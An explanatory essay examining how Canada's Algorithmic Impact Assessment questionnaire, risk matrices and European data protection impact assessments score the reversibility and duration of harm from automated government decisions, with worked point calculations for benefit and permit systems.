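# Irreversibility and duration of harm in algorithmic impact scoring

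## What is an algorithmic impact score, and why does it ask about reversibility and duration?

An algorithmic impact score is a number or grade for the harm that an automated system could do to people or society. Officials usually work it out from a questionnaire before the system goes into use, and the result determines how much oversight the system gets. Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete such a questionnaire, and two of the criteria are whether anyone could reverse the system's effects and how long those effects would last.

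For example, staff at Employment Insurance, Canada's federal unemployment benefit, may have to recalculate a claimant's benefit when new information arrives. This has led to about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, with more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To cut the backlog, the responsible department trained a model to sort old, inactive claims by whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program can then close the "no change" files so that officers can concentrate on the rest.

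Federal rules required the department to assess the model. In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, released on the federal Open Government Portal in April 2024, staff described the effects of the decision as "Reversible" and "most likely to be brief". Each answer added one point to a total of 30, which put the model in Level I, the lowest of four. The department's *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services* still lists the model among its working systems.

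The worst case that staff identified was a person entitled to a higher benefit whose file the model marks "no change". An officer will redo the calculation if that person makes an inquiry, and agents check a random sample of the files. If the person doesn't inquire and the file isn't checked, the underpayment stands. The box for justifying the two answers contains a paragraph about backlogs and officers' workload, not reversibility or duration. Employment and Social Development Canada's earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a similar model, did give a reason, which was that this was a one-time decision about claims that were no longer active. For that model, staff estimated the loss from a wrongly closed file at $300 (median) or $900 (average). Even a $300 loss may not be reversible for someone who never learns of it.

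### What an impact assessment is for

The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) defines impact assessment as identifying the future consequences of a current or planned action. It defines an impact as the difference between what would happen with the action and what would happen without it. For the Employment Insurance model, the alternative is that an officer eventually opens the file. The practice comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act took effect on 1 January 1970, and most countries now require something similar for development projects. The standards body ISO (2025) has issued guidance on assessing how AI systems affect individuals, groups and society.

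The organisation that wants to use the system generally completes the assessment itself. Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department does so at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, then publishes the result. The resulting impact level determines requirements such as peer review and how much humans must be involved in decisions. The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), a template for legislation, also place the assessment before deployment, and add an expert audit and public consultation for high-risk systems. The drafters stress that an impact assessment "is not a licensing procedure". It produces a report, and the public authority still decides whether to use the system, subject to any other law that applies.

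A score therefore mostly affects how carefully an authority proceeds, which is a good reason to ask about reversibility. Appeals, monitoring and periodic review come into play after a system has begun making mistakes, and they help people whose losses can still be reversed. When a loss can't be reversed, only precautions taken beforehand help, so officials need to know in advance whether the harm would be reversible. Duration matters for a simpler reason. A shortfall of $50 a week adds up to $100 after two weeks and $13,000 after five years.

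### The vocabulary

A burst water pipe in a block of flats illustrates the main terms. *Severity* is how bad the harm is, such as whether the ceiling gets damp or collapses. *Likelihood* is the chance that the harm happens in a given period, such as one winter. *Scope* is how many people it reaches, from one household to the whole building. *Duration* is how long it lasts, such as the three weeks the walls take to dry. *Reversibility* is how far the people affected can return to the condition they would have been in without the harm. Residents can have the ceiling repaired, but they can't recover ruined photographs that had no other copies.

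Harms that are hard to reverse often last a long time, but not always. If a faulty watchlist keeps a traveller off a flight to a funeral, the traveller loses only one day, but the loss can't be reversed. A wrong date of birth may stay in a register for thirty years, yet a clerk can correct it in a minute. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has a separate question for reversibility and for duration, each with four ranked answers. The reversibility answers are "Reversible", "Likely reversible", "Difficult to reverse" and "Irreversible", while the duration answers range from brief impacts to "Most impacts are perpetual".

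Other papers use these terms differently. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for AI agents that act through software tools, treats an action as reversible if the environment offers an operation that restores the prior state. A user can discard a draft, for example, but cannot recover data deleted from a store with no version history. The paper uses "scope" to mean whether an effect stays within the user's own files or reaches another party, rather than how many people it affects. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) separates severity (the intensity of a harm) from magnitude and plausibility. Its heading for magnitude lists "breadth, scale, and persistence", but the definition underneath covers only how many people a harm could affect and omits duration.

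### Adding, multiplying and reading a grid

Canada's questionnaire combines staff's ratings of a system on several criteria by adding them up. A sum is easy to follow, but the total doesn't show where the points came from. Of the 30 points for the Employment Insurance model, 18 came from questions about data, including 4 for using several data sources and 4 for connecting to other computer systems. Reversibility and duration contributed 2. One grave answer adds only the points assigned to it. The cut-offs that turn a total into a level are also conventions. Under different versions of the questionnaire, the earlier model reached Level II with 27 points and the later one Level I with 30.

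Multiplication makes the effect of each rating depend on the others. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 1 to 4. A hazard rated 4 and 1 and a hazard rated 3 and 2 both add up to 5, but their products are 4 and 6. The chip maker NVIDIA uses a partly multiplicative formula. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, score each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

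Frequency takes a value from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2. A transient hazard gets 0.5 for duration and a permanent one gets 2. If the onset is instantaneous, changing the duration from transient to permanent raises the first bracket from 2.5 to 4 and multiplies the whole score by 1.6. If the onset is gradual, the same change raises the bracket from 1 to 2.5 and multiplies the score by 2.5, which is the largest increase permanence can produce. Frequency can multiply the score by 4. NVIDIA labels the first bracket "severity", but it measures only the timing of the harm, and the formula has no term for the number of people harmed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, gave NVIDIA 0% for the precision of its risk-modelling method, partly because it was unclear how the company arrives at ratings such as duration.

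A grid, or risk matrix, needs no arithmetic from its user. The rows might stand for likelihood and the columns for severity, and the cell where they meet carries a label such as "medium" or "high". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that little research had rigorously tested whether these grids improve decisions. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, the bands on each axis typically differ by a factor of ten, so risks within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100. A grid of likelihood against severity also has no axis for reversibility or duration, so an assessor has to count them as part of severity or leave them out.

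### What ordinal scales can show

These methods usually use ratings from ordinal scales, which put things in order without fixing the distances between them. For example, "Difficult to reverse" is worse than "Likely reversible", but the scale doesn't define how much worse. Krisper (2021) argues in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that sums and products of such ranks have no defined meaning, because the numbers are only placeholders for labels.

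This may sound like pedantry, but the choice of placeholders can change which system comes out worse. The following invented cases use Canada's answers with two possible numberings:

| Answers | Ranks numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 | Ranks numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, but brief | 4 + 1 = 5 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| Difficult to reverse, and lasting years | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Both numberings keep the answers in the same order, so the order gives no reason to prefer either. The European Law Institute's sample question on reversibility leaves the choice open, assigning 0, 1 and 2 to the milder answers and "3 or higher" to an irreversible impact. Its drafters declined to set the weights for a full questionnaire, in part because they regarded weighting as "to some extent also a political exercise". That seems right, because whoever picks the number decides how many lesser concerns a permanent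 harm outweighs.

Multiplied ranks can even invert the true order of two risks. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On his scales the car gets 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, a score of 6, while the plane gets 4 and 1, a score of 4. Yet the plane loses 200 litres a year and the car 26. (Krisper puts the car's annual loss at about 100 litres, an arithmetical slip that does not affect the point.)

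When the top category of a scale has no upper limit, the worst risks also fall into the same category even if they are orders of magnitude apart. This is a ceiling effect. Lower on the scale, sorting a measurable quantity into broad bands hides differences in a similar way. For example, "Impacts can last years" covers both two years and forty.

Krisper proposes replacing ranks with measured quantities and probability distributions. This is sound advice for oil leaks, but it is harder to follow for an official who must judge, without data, whether a refused claimant could recover. In that case, a rough ranking at least records which outcome the official thought worse, though not how unsure the official was. The Government of Canada instructs respondents who don't know an answer to select the lowest-scoring option, so a "don't know" about reversibility counts as "Reversible".

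### Harm to one person and harm to everyone

An irreversible civilizational outcome is a permanent loss for humanity as a whole, such as extinction or a lasting regime that nobody can correct. Unlike other disasters, however large, it allows no recovery.

As written, the two criteria cover such an outcome, since it is irreversible and its effects are perpetual. But the Canadian questions ask about impacts "resulting from the decision", and an official answering them will probably think of a decision about one person's claim or permit. It is therefore unclear whether the criteria detect permanent harm at any scale or only harm to the person who receives a decision.

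People who work on present harms, such as wrongful benefit refusals and discrimination, need criteria that are sensitive to small-scale harms. If "reversible" comes to mean only that an appeal exists, a system can qualify for light safeguards even though some of the people it wrongs lose a home that back payment will not return to them. People working on present harms also have reason to be wary of a scale that includes catastrophes, because one eviction looks negligible if extinction is the standard for "irreversible".

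For people concerned mainly with catastrophe, the danger is that answers to a mandatory form's questions about reversibility and duration will be misleading. A system will score low on both criteria if each of its decisions is minor and correctable, even if thousands of those decisions together change society in a way that nobody can undo.

The two groups already share a scale in at least one large study. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to dangerous capabilities. The experts did this over three rounds and could see one another's anonymous reasoning. Severity ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Even assuming pragmatic safeguards, the experts' average estimate for every risk was more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

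The "catastrophic" grade, however, is so broad that two million deaths and human extinction would both get a 5. It starts at more than 1 million deaths or USD 100 billion in losses, and it also includes "authoritarian lock-in". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the examples within a grade may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

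Their scale covers ten areas of harm that do not include reversibility, but at least one expert considered it when choosing top concerns. This expert set aside privacy breaches as probable but likely to be mitigated, and favoured risks that are "potentially irreversible once they manifest". The expert listed overreliance first, describing the gradual loss of human judgment as societies delegate more decisions to AI systems. An assessment that considers one decision at a time could easily miss this loss.

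## How does Canada's questionnaire turn the two criteria into an impact level?

Canada's questionnaire covers the effects of individual decisions because departments have to complete it only for systems that help make such decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which staffs the committee of ministers that sets management rules for the federal government, sets this requirement in its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The 2023 version applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. A decision is administrative if an official makes it under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown and it affects legal rights, privileges or interests.

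The technology can be as simple as a set of rules written by staff, as with the two tools in Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which sort work permit applications and approve the eligibility of routine ones. Clients can include the government's own employees. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers a prototype assistant for agents who clear a backlog of federal pay cases. The directive used to have a narrower focus, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* described as services to external clients, such as employment insurance and passports.

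The directive doesn't cover systems in test environments or systems that support policy decisions. In its guidance on scope, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2024) suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily in such cases. A model that helps ministers choose a policy may affect far more people than a permit tool, but departments don't have to score it under the directive.

### From answers to a level

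Staff first answer the risk questions, whose points add up to the raw impact score. The Government of Canada's page for the tool, dated 28 May 2026, lists 65 of these questions in six areas:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The two criteria sit in the impact area, which is worth slightly less than the data area.

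Staff then answer 41 questions about mitigation, meaning consultations and safeguards, for up to 77 points. If they earn at least 80% of those points, which takes 62, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result is the "current score", and its percentage of the maximum determines the level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76% upwards, so each level spans about 42 points. (Because the bands use whole percentages, a few totals fall between two of them. For example, 43 points is 25.4%. The page doesn't explain how the tool rounds.)

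For example, staff assessed the pay assistant with an earlier version of the questionnaire, which had a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. They earned 37 mitigation points, just over 80% of the maximum, so the questionnaire cut the raw score of 54 to 46. That is 37% of the maximum risk score, which is Level II. Staff at the immigration department earned 35 mitigation points for the work permit tools, two too few for a deduction, so the raw score of 52 stood. That was also Level II.

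### What the two answers are worth

The first question is "Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible?" and the second is "How long will impacts from the decision last?" Staff are then asked to explain both answers in a text box.

In published results, "Reversible" adds 1 point and "Likely reversible" adds 2. For duration, impacts that are "most likely to be brief" add 1 point, while impacts that may last months, with some lingering longer, add 2. If the sequence continues, the two more severe answers to each question are worth 3 and 4 points.

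The totals support that reading. On an earlier page for the tool, the Government of Canada gave the impact area a maximum of 42 points. Published results from the same period show three yes-or-no questions in that area worth 4, 4 and 2 points, which leaves 32. Seven more questions have graded answers, two on the criteria and five on the size of the impact on matters such as rights, health and economic interests. If each goes up to 4, they account for 28 points. The remaining 4 would then be the score for full automation, which is plausible because partial automation gets 2. The weights are also easy to change. The Government of Canada explains in the notes to the tool's public code that each answer's code ends in its number of points, so "item1-3" adds 3. The calculations below assume that both questions run from 1 to 4 and that the 2026 version kept those weights.

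On that assumption, the two criteria contribute 2 points with the mildest pair of answers and 8 with the gravest. The difference of 6 points is 3.6% of the maximum score, or about a seventh of a band. In the earlier version it was 4.8% of the maximum. The share fell because the rest of the questionnaire grew while the points for these two criteria stayed the same.

The effect on a real system depends on how close its score is to a boundary between impact levels. The next table shows the two assessments above, and the one for the Employment Insurance model that closes "no change" files, with only the answers on reversibility and duration changed to the most severe ones. All three assessments used the 126-point version of the questionnaire.

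| System | Published score | With "Irreversible" and "perpetual" |
|---|---|---|
| Employment Insurance model | 30 points, 24%, Level I | 36 points, 29%, Level II |
| Work permit tools | 52 points, 41%, Level II | 57 points, 45%, Level II |
| Pay assistant, after deduction | 46 points, 37%, Level II | 50 points, 40%, Level II |

If every effect were permanent, the work permit tools and the pay assistant would stay at the same level, but the Employment Insurance model would move up. An answer of "Irreversible" alone would have been enough to move it, by bringing its total to 33 points, or 26.2%, but any other 3 points would have had the same effect. The two criteria can therefore decide a level, but only when the other answers have already brought the total close to a boundary.

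### Permanent harm against personal data

Several questions about data can add more points than changing an answer from "Reversible" to "Irreversible", which adds 3. In the results for the Employment and Social Development Canada model, using personal information added 4 points, as did the model's links to other IT systems. Using the personal information in a decision about the same person added another 2. A department that uses someone's personal information to decide that person's claim therefore receives 6 points, the same number that changing both criteria from the mildest answer to the most severe would add.

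Weighting data heavily has some justification, but it does little to separate a system that can ruin someone from one that can delay a letter. Personal information can leak, and a mistake in one database can spread to every system connected to it. Staff can also answer questions about data more consistently, since they know whether a system connects to another one but have to guess how long a refusal will affect someone. But nearly every system that handles benefits or permits uses personal information, so the points for data raise the total for all of them.

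According to *AI Governance on the Ground*, a study by the World Privacy Forum, the Secretariat sets each question's points by judging its significance relative to the other questions. This is a reasonable way to compare two questions, but it doesn't ensure a sensible total when one answer is extreme. The World Privacy Forum also warned that misusing measurements can open a gap between what people want governance tools to do and what the tools achieve.

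The first version of the questionnaire scored these matters separately. Its results page, preserved as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, lists scores for impact on individuals and entities, impact on government institutions, data management, procedural fairness and complexity. A reader could have seen a high score for impact on individuals next to a low one for data management.

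Even the whole impact area can't raise a system above Level II on its own. If staff give the gravest possible answer to all its questions, so that the effects on rights, health and income are very high as well as irreversible and perpetual, the system scores 52 points, or 31% of the maximum. To reach Level IV, it would need another 77 of the 117 points available elsewhere. Conversely, a system with "Reversible" and "brief" as its answers on reversibility and duration, but the maximum on every other question, would score 163 points, or 96%, and reach Level IV.

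### How mitigation reduces the score

The 15% deduction applies to the whole raw score, so it also reduces the points for irreversibility, whether or not the department has done anything to make the harm easier to undo. It raises the threshold for Level IV the most, from about 76% of the maximum raw score to about 88%. The threshold for Level III rises from about 51% to about 59%.

Many of the mitigation points are for keeping good records. In the assessment of the Employment Insurance model, an audit trail of the system's recommendations, a log of changes to the model and a clear assignment of accountability earned 2 points each. A recourse process for clients who want to challenge a decision earned the same. A department could forgo the 2 points for recourse and still reach 80%, although the directive separately requires it to tell clients about any recourse that applies. Records help officials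 find and correct mistakes, so it makes sense to reward them where a correction restores what the client lost. When the harm is irreversible, records mostly help to establish afterwards what went wrong.

Recourse can also count twice. Staff at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada supported the answer "Reversible" partly by pointing out that refused applicants can reapply or go to court. The same kind of process can then earn mitigation points, which can lead to the deduction.

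After the tool has assigned a level, implementing the safeguards the directive requires at that level doesn't lower it. Only a new assessment with updated information can lower the level. This at least prevents a department from meeting the Level III requirements and then declaring the system Level II.

### When staff don't know the answer

Under the Government of Canada's rule, an unknown answer gets the lowest-scoring option on both risk and mitigation questions. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where the lowest option usually adds no points, so a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. On risk questions, however, the rule can understate the harm. Staff who don't know whether a wrongful refusal would make people lose their homes choose "Reversible" and "brief", which together add 2 points when the correct answers might add 8.

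The published assessment shows "Reversible" whether the official who chose it was confident or unsure. Readers might learn of any doubt from the text box, but only if staff mention it there. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the online form for version 0.10.0, also starts at the lowest level and displays "Impact Level: 1" before anyone has answered a question.

The problem is worse at the first assessment, when departments know least about a system's effects but use the result to plan consultations and safeguards. The second assessment and the scheduled reviews after launch let them replace guesses with evidence. But evidence about lasting harm usually takes time to appear, and a department can't tell from a three-month pilot whether an effect lasts for years.

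If unknown answers received the highest score instead, ordinary software could be referred to ministers, because a new system has many unknowns. Departments would also have a reason to write down a confident guess instead of admitting doubt. A narrower rule that treats only an unknown answer about reversibility as grave would add at most 3 points under the present weights, so it would limit these problems but add little protection.

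### What each level requires

The next table lists the main requirements for each level. They come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which shows a proposed revision beside the text then in force.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
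| Human role | System may decide without direct human involvement | Same as Level I | A human must make the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General account of how the system works | Also reasons to each client who is refused | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is the senior official in charge of the programme, and the deputy head runs the department. From Level II upwards, departments must also analyse how the system might affect different population groups. Training becomes more technical at Level III.

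The 2023 version was similar but required less at the lower levels, with no notice to clients at Level I and no specific approval at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, it also required plans for continuing the service if the system became unavailable. The proposal dropped this requirement from the table.

The boundary between Levels II and III probably matters most to a person who depends on a decision, because a human has to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Level IV also adds a second expert and moves approval from the department to the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Treasury Board approval has been the most stable part of the scheme. It already appears in an early draft, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, where a Level IV system "requires specific authority from Treasury Board".

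### How the level descriptions changed

That draft didn't mention reversibility or duration. It ranked systems by the size of their impact on the rights or interests of "an individual, community, organization", society or the environment, and by how much harm could reasonably follow. The harm came from an "erroneous decision" at Level I and from "compromise", a word that normally refers to a breach of security, at Level II and above. At Level IV the harm was "serious to catastrophic".

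By 2023, the level definitions no longer mentioned catastrophic harm and instead used the two criteria, reversibility and duration. In that year's version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wrote that Level I decisions "will often lead to impacts that are reversible and brief". Level II impacts were likely reversible and short-term, Level III impacts could be difficult to reverse and were ongoing, and Level IV impacts were "irreversible and perpetual". The word "often" leaves room for exceptions. The Government of Canada's page for the tool at the time described the levels without that qualification, as "distinguished based on criteria of reversibility and expected duration". In the questionnaire on that page, the two criteria could contribute at most 8 of 126 points.

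The November 2024 proposal moved the criteria into the main sentence of each description. A Level IV decision would now "likely have very high, irreversible and perpetual impacts" on some or all of a list of interests, from individual rights to the sustainability of an ecosystem. The list omitted society as a whole, which the early draft had named. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also added sentences about the context in which the system operates and the sensitivity of its data. This brought the descriptions closer to the questionnaire, where context and data account for most of the points.

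Joining the criteria this way leaves some decisions that no level describes. For example, a missed funeral is an irreversible but brief loss, and the levels pair irreversible effects only with perpetual ones. The proposal also tied the size of the impact to these levels, so a moderate but permanent loss doesn't fit any of them either. The questionnaire works better for such cases because its questions cover each criterion separately.

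The revised directive was due to be published in late spring 2025, according to *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page on the directive's history. The revised text has been in force since June 2025 and differs from the proposal in some details. For example, the tool's 2026 page places consultation with lawyers in subsection 6.3.12, whereas the proposal had it in 6.3.10. The tool page does reflect the proposal's three-part structure of decision, context and data. Its claim that impact levels "also vary based on the duration and reversibility of the decision" is more modest than the earlier one about the criteria and closer to how the scoring works.

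A defender of the scoring could reply that the descriptions only portray a typical system at each level, and that a decision causing permanent harm will probably also involve very high stakes and vulnerable clients, which add points of their own. On this view, the total would match the descriptions fairly well even though the two criteria contribute little to it.

A hypothetical system that automatically refuses subsistence benefits can test this. If staff assess it under the 126-point version and give the gravest answer to every question in the impact area, it scores 42 points there. It gets 3 more for intense public scrutiny, 3 for vulnerable clients, 4 for very high stakes and 1 because the decision concerns social assistance. Questions about data sources add 20, as they did for the work permit tools. The total is 73 points, or 58%.

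The defence is partly right, since the related answers lift the system to Level III. But Level IV would take 96 points. If the department earns 80% of the mitigation points, the score falls to 62, or 49%, which is Level II, although four more points elsewhere would keep it in Level III. At Level II, the department could let the system refuse claims with no human directly involved, even though its own staff had rated the effects as very high, irreversible and perpetual.

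## How do data protection impact assessments treat lasting harm?

Under European data protection law, an organisation that wants to use personal data in a risky way must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). It usually rates each risk by likelihood and severity, with no equivalent of Canada's point total. There are no separate questions about reversibility and duration, which count only as part of severity. A permanent harm can therefore reach the top severity grade by itself, but a low likelihood rating can offset this.

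### When the law requires a DPIA

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to individuals' rights and freedoms. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must carry out the assessment. The GDPR replaced a system of notifying regulators in advance with one in which organisations assess themselves, according to *DPIA*, Rijo's (2026) explainer for the trade publication PPC Land.

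Three kinds of processing always need a DPIA: large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records; large-scale monitoring of public places; and systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. For other processing, the Article 29 Working Party, the EU regulators' group that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), listed nine warning signs in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), often called WP248. Processing that shows two of these signs usually needs a DPIA. A system that scores benefit claimants for fraud would probably show at least five, because it scores people, combines datasets, works on a large scale, concerns vulnerable people and can cut someone off from a service.

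None of the nine signs is about how long a harm lasts. The one for large-scale processing mentions "duration, or permanence", but this refers to the processing itself. That doesn't determine how long any harm lasts, since a calculation that takes a second can leave someone in debt for years.

The Article 29 Working Party interpreted "rights and freedoms" as mainly privacy and data protection, but also other fundamental rights such as freedom of movement and protection from discrimination. It required controllers to assess risks from the point of view of the people whose data they use, whereas information security is usually concerned with the risk to the organisation. A controller can't meet its responsibility by buying insurance. This rule is sensible for lasting harm because a payout may protect the controller's budget without restoring what the person lost.

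### How the French scale grades severity

The GDPR doesn't prescribe a severity scale. The French regulator, CNIL, offers one with four grades in *PIA, knowledge bases* (2018). (PIA stands for privacy impact assessment, which CNIL uses interchangeably with DPIA.)

| Grade | Consequences for the person | Some of CNIL's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or a few inconveniences that the person overcomes without any problem | Time lost repeating formalities, unwanted mail |
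| 2. Limited | Significant inconveniences that the person can overcome despite a few difficulties | Fines imposed in error, denial of access to administrative services |
| 3. Significant | Significant consequences that the person should be able to overcome, but with real and serious difficulties | Loss of housing, loss of employment, divorce |
| 4. Maximum | Significant or even irreversible consequences that the person may not overcome | Death, substantial debts, inability to work, loss of family ties |

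Other examples in the top grade are permanent injury, long-term psychological illness, a criminal penalty, loss of access to water or electricity, and loss of evidence needed in a court case.

The grades depend on how hard it is for a person to overcome the consequences, which differs from whether anyone can reverse them. A traveller who misses a funeral can't attend it later but will usually recover from the loss. An office might be able to cancel a mistaken debt with one entry, yet the debt could ruin a person who doesn't know how to challenge it. The grades also depend on the person's resources. Two months without benefits may only inconvenience someone with savings, but it may lead to eviction for someone who has none.

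This makes it harder to satisfy the French test by pointing to an appeal process, as staff did for Canada's work permit tools. But it also requires knowledge that a benefits office may not have. Under Article 35, controllers must seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", and claimants probably know best how long they could manage without a payment.

The scale measures the overall burden on a person, so permanent harms don't all get the top grade. CNIL puts an invasion of privacy "with irreversible damage" in grade 3, along with unique lost opportunities such as a refused university place. Transient headaches are grade 1, serious ailments that cause long-term harm are grade 3, and permanent ailments are grade 4. There is a good case for giving permanent harms different grades, since a small scar and paralysis shouldn't get the same rating. But someone who sees only a "3" can't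 tell whether the assessor expected the harm to last a year or forever.

CNIL's *Methodology for Privacy Risk Management* (2012) gave lasting harm less weight than the 2018 edition does. Assessors rated the damage and how easily the data identified someone, each from 1 to 4, and added the two scores. A sum below 5 was negligible, 5 was limited, 6 was significant and anything higher was maximum. An irreversible harm (4) involving data that identified almost nobody (1) was therefore rated "Limited", while a harm that people could overcome (3) was rated "Maximum" if the data identified them fully (4). In the 2018 edition, the impact on people mainly determines the grade, and ease of identification is one of several optional adjustments.

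### Irreversible consequences and the duty to consult

After choosing safeguards, the controller rates the risk that remains. If it is still high, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection regulator before processing begins. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases.

WP248 connects this duty to irreversibility. Its first example of an unacceptably high residual risk is one where people may face "significant, or even irreversible, consequences, which they may not overcome". This wording is nearly identical to CNIL's description of its top grade, which dates from 2012 or earlier. The second is a case where it seems obvious that the risk will occur, such as an attack through a well-known weakness that nobody has fixed. The Article 29 Working Party joined the two examples with "and/or", so grave consequences can apparently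 make a risk unacceptable even if they are unlikely.

The two documents differ on which consequences a person may be unable to overcome. The Working Party's examples are a threat to life, "a layoff" and "a financial jeopardy", but CNIL puts loss of employment in grade 3, which covers consequences a person should be able to overcome. Two employers facing the same risk could therefore decide differently whether to consult, depending on which document they followed.

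The controller also decides whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. In the guidelines' example, an organisation that stores personal data on laptops adds encryption and secure backups, judges the risk sufficiently reduced and goes ahead without consulting anyone. A regulator can later disagree, and failing to carry out a required DPIA or to consult when necessary can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Rijo reports that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low and still received a fine under Article 35. But a fine comes after the processing has started, which may be too late for someone whose loss is permanent.

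Benefit systems may face a stricter rule. Article 36 lets national law require organisations to consult the regulator, or even get its prior authorisation, for tasks in the public interest, including social protection. Where a country has such a law, the benefits office has to involve the regulator even if it rates every risk as low.

### A benefit fraud score on the French grid

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to score 200,000 claimants for fraud. The office suspends payments to the highest-scoring claimants and, after an investigation, may demand that they repay several years of benefits.

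When the model wrongly flags a claimant, the severity grade depends on which consequences the assessor counts. Filling in the forms again is grade 1. The suspension resembles a denial of access to administrative services, which is grade 2. If the claimant falls behind on rent and loses the flat, that is grade 3. A mistaken demand to repay years of benefits creates a substantial debt, which is grade 4. CNIL intends the grades to cover indirect as well as direct impacts, so the assessor should count all of these consequences and choose 4.

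Likelihood also has four grades, from "does not seem possible" to "extremely easy". CNIL illustrates them with the theft of paper documents, which rates 1 if the papers are in a room with a badge reader and an access code, and 4 if they are in a public lobby. The office can adapt the scale to a model's errors, though it wasn't designed for them. An officer reviews every case before the office demands money, so the office decides that a mistaken demand "seems difficult" and rates it 2. It then adds a second review and lowers the rating to 1.

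In its *Explainer* (2026) for a new DPIA template, the EDPB gives the usual formula as likelihood × severity. For the fraud score, this is 2 × 4 = 8 before the second review and 1 × 4 = 4 afterwards. A trivial nuisance that is extremely easy to cause, such as an extra form for every claimant, also scores 4. The controller sets its own threshold for acceptable risk. If the office counts anything up to 4 as low, the residual risk doesn't require it to consult the regulator, even though the debt would be just as ruinous as before.

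The result also depends on whether the office rates the likelihood of harm to each claimant or to any claimant. If the model and the reviews together produce a mistaken demand for one claimant in a thousand, each claimant's risk looks small. But among 200,000 claimants, that is 200 people, so someone is practically certain to be harmed. CNIL defines likelihood as the feasibility of a risk occurring, which fits the second reading better. That makes the likelihood 4 and the product 16, the highest possible.

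CNIL's 2012 method limited this kind of offsetting. A controller could accept a risk with high severity and low likelihood only if it showed that the severity couldn't be reduced and that the likelihood was negligible. The benefits office would struggle to meet the first condition, because it could reduce the severity by continuing to pay claimants during an investigation or by limiting monthly repayments. The method made an exception for processing whose benefits greatly outweighed the risks. CNIL's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) Methodology* (2015) has no such rule. The controller must check that treating each risk better would not be useful or possible, then decide whether the risks are acceptable and justify the answer. A controller could conclude that further improvement isn't useful because the harm is already unlikely. This seems a loss for people facing lasting harm, since the old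 rule required controllers to try to reduce the severity of a harm before relying on its low likelihood.

### Harm from a system that works as designed

A more basic problem with putting the fraud score on the French grid is that the form in CNIL's *PIA, templates* (2018) has rows for only three events: illegitimate access to data, unwanted changes to data and the disappearance of data. These cover some harm to claimants, such as the 2015 method's example of people who do not receive social benefits because their applications vanish. But the form has no row for cases where a fraud model wrongly flags someone based on accurate records that nobody has stolen, altered or lost.

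A defender of the method could answer that the risk grid is only half of it. The other half covers legal principles, such as a legitimate purpose and limits on data collection, which CNIL calls "non-negotiable" whatever the severity or likelihood of the risks. An office therefore can't excuse unlawful processing by rating its risks as low. But a model could satisfy these principles and still make harmful mistakes, and the assessor would have no obvious place to rate them.

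The EDPB's new *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) fills this gap. It has a separate table for threats from the processing as planned, which the EDPB says "exist even if everything works exactly as designed". Controllers then rate those threats alongside accidents and attacks. The benefits office would have to list wrongful suspensions and repayment demands and rate the likelihood and severity of each.

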